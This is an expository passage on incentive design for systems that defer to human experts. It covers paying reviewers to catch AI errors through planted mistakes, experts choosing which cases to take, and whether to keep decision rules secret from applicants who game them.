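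In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) show how expensive it can become to motivate people to check an AI's answers. In a simple version of their model, a worker who exerts effort e catches an AI error with probability e, at a personal cost of e²/2, and earns R for each correct final answer. Effort changes the result only if the AI was wrong, which happens with probability p, so the worker chooses e = R·p. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer must set R at 5 if the AI errs on 10% of cases and at 50 if it errs on 1%. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to maintain effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

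Their remedy is to plant wrong AI answers in a share ρ of the tasks and pay a bonus b for each one the worker corrects. Effort then equals ρ·b, however good the AI is. Planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 keeps effort at 0.5 and costs 0.25 per task on average.

Deferral avoids this trap if the expert answers without seeing the model's answer, because effort then matters on every deferred case, but the trap returns if the service shows the model's answer. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person may rationally accept the AI's advice even when they know they are more accurate, because overriding it takes more effort than the gain is worth.

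The service still has to pay the expert to be careful. Suppose careful work raises the expert's accuracy on hard cases from 65% to 85%, and the expert would want an extra $2 per case to do it. A bonus of $10 for each right answer is just enough, since 0.20 × $10 = $2. If the service can check only 5% of deferred cases, the bonus for a right answer on a checked case has to be $200. The average cost is $8.50 per deferred case either way, provided that the expert can't tell which cases the service will check.

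A rule that learns from the expert's record creates another incentive. In the running example, the service defers hard cases as long as the expert appears to be at least 70% accurate on them. A salaried expert who dislikes hard cases can avoid them by letting accuracy fall below 70%, and the system then loses its three points. An expert who wants more cases may instead take unusual care on the test that decides which cases they receive.

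Nobody has measured this under a deferral rule, but doctors respond to how work reaches them. Chan's *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (2016) found that emergency physicians kept patients longer when they expected more work to arrive. Stanford FSI's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians* reports that stays were 11 to 15% shorter when physicians divided patients among themselves instead of receiving them from a nurse, mainly because colleagues could see who was really busy. A deferral system that sends cases to whoever seems to be free lacks that information, as the nurse did. Chan's *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* found that physicians accept fewer patients near the end of a shift and spend less time on those they do accept.

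Pay per case affects which cases people choose. Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues (2023), in *Negative externality on service level across priority classes*, studied more than 2.1 million scans on a platform where 115 radiologists working from home pick their next scan. The radiologists often chose scans that paid well for the work involved over higher-priority scans, which were delayed as a result. Quiroga says in West Virginia University's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023) that the radiologists did not neglect medically urgent scans. The delays affected cases with a medium, mostly administrative priority. *Discretionary Task Ordering*, based on 2.4 million radiological diagnoses, found that doctors also favour tasks they expect to finish quickly, and that departing from the assigned order lowers their productivity. Deferral sends experts the hard cases,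 which are probably slow and poorly paid for the time they take. A flat fee per case would then reward experts for postponing or rushing the cases the service needs them for.

No deferral theorem covers experts who choose how hard to work, which cases to take or how capable to appear. Montreuil and colleagues state in their paper on separated losses that changes in expert behaviour would need a different model. If getting more hard cases at the same fee makes an expert less careful with all of them, comparing a(x) with p(x) case by case is not enough, as with fatigue. The service then has to choose the rule and the pay together. This is another announced-rule game, with the expert as the second player. FALCON doesn't cover it either, because its simulated expert tires but has no preferences.

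### Whether to hide the rule

Keeping a rule secret stops applicants from responding to it precisely, but secrecy isn't always the best defence. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a learner gains by hiding its random choices from an adversary, but gains more by revealing them to strategic people, because it can then control how they respond.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the system's error when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error when they know it. A small mistake in the guess can have a large effect because people who manipulate their scores cluster right at the boundary. In the one-score example with symmetric review, suppose the true threshold is 1 but applicants believe it is 0.95. The two thresholds give different approval decisions for only 1.25% of unaltered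 scores. But everyone between −0.05 and 0.95 moves to 0.95 and lands in the review zone. Half of all applicants go to review instead of a quarter, and the loss doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

Secrecy can also reduce the system's loss. If the system never abstains and approves scores of 0 or higher, but applicants believe that −0.1 is enough, the unqualified ones raise their scores only to −0.1 and the model rejects them. The loss falls from 0.25 to zero, at least until they learn the true cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues argue that people do learn such rules, and mention a crowdsourced effort to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. In their experiments on loan data, secrecy could disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from.

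When a decision-maker updates a secret rule, applicants adapt late because they respond to the rules they have already seen. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model applicants who react to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, the decision-maker can make about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a public rule, or ten times as many for γ = 0.9. The result applies to decision-makers that don't randomise and assumes that some rule would make no mistakes.

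The best field evidence is more favourable to keeping the rule secret. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) offered 1,557 people in Kenya money if an app judged from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. Revealing the rule lowered the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average. The loss was about 8% for a method that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake. Secrecy therefore protected the standard methods, but the method designed to resist manipulation needed it much less. The experiment didn't involve deferral, and a service that runs for years gives people far more time to learn.

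A deferral service should therefore choose a rule that would still work if it leaked, and keep secret only which cases it will check. Yin and colleagues do this with planted errors: workers know the share of planted tasks and the bonus, but shouldn't be able to recognise the tasks themselves. Random checks can deter applicants in the same way, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies audit risk as a separate tool. If a service audits one approval in five, and every applicant it catches loses the approval and receives a penalty worth four approvals, the expected gain from manipulation is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, before subtracting the cost of altering the score. Such audits work only if the auditor reliably recognises altered scores.
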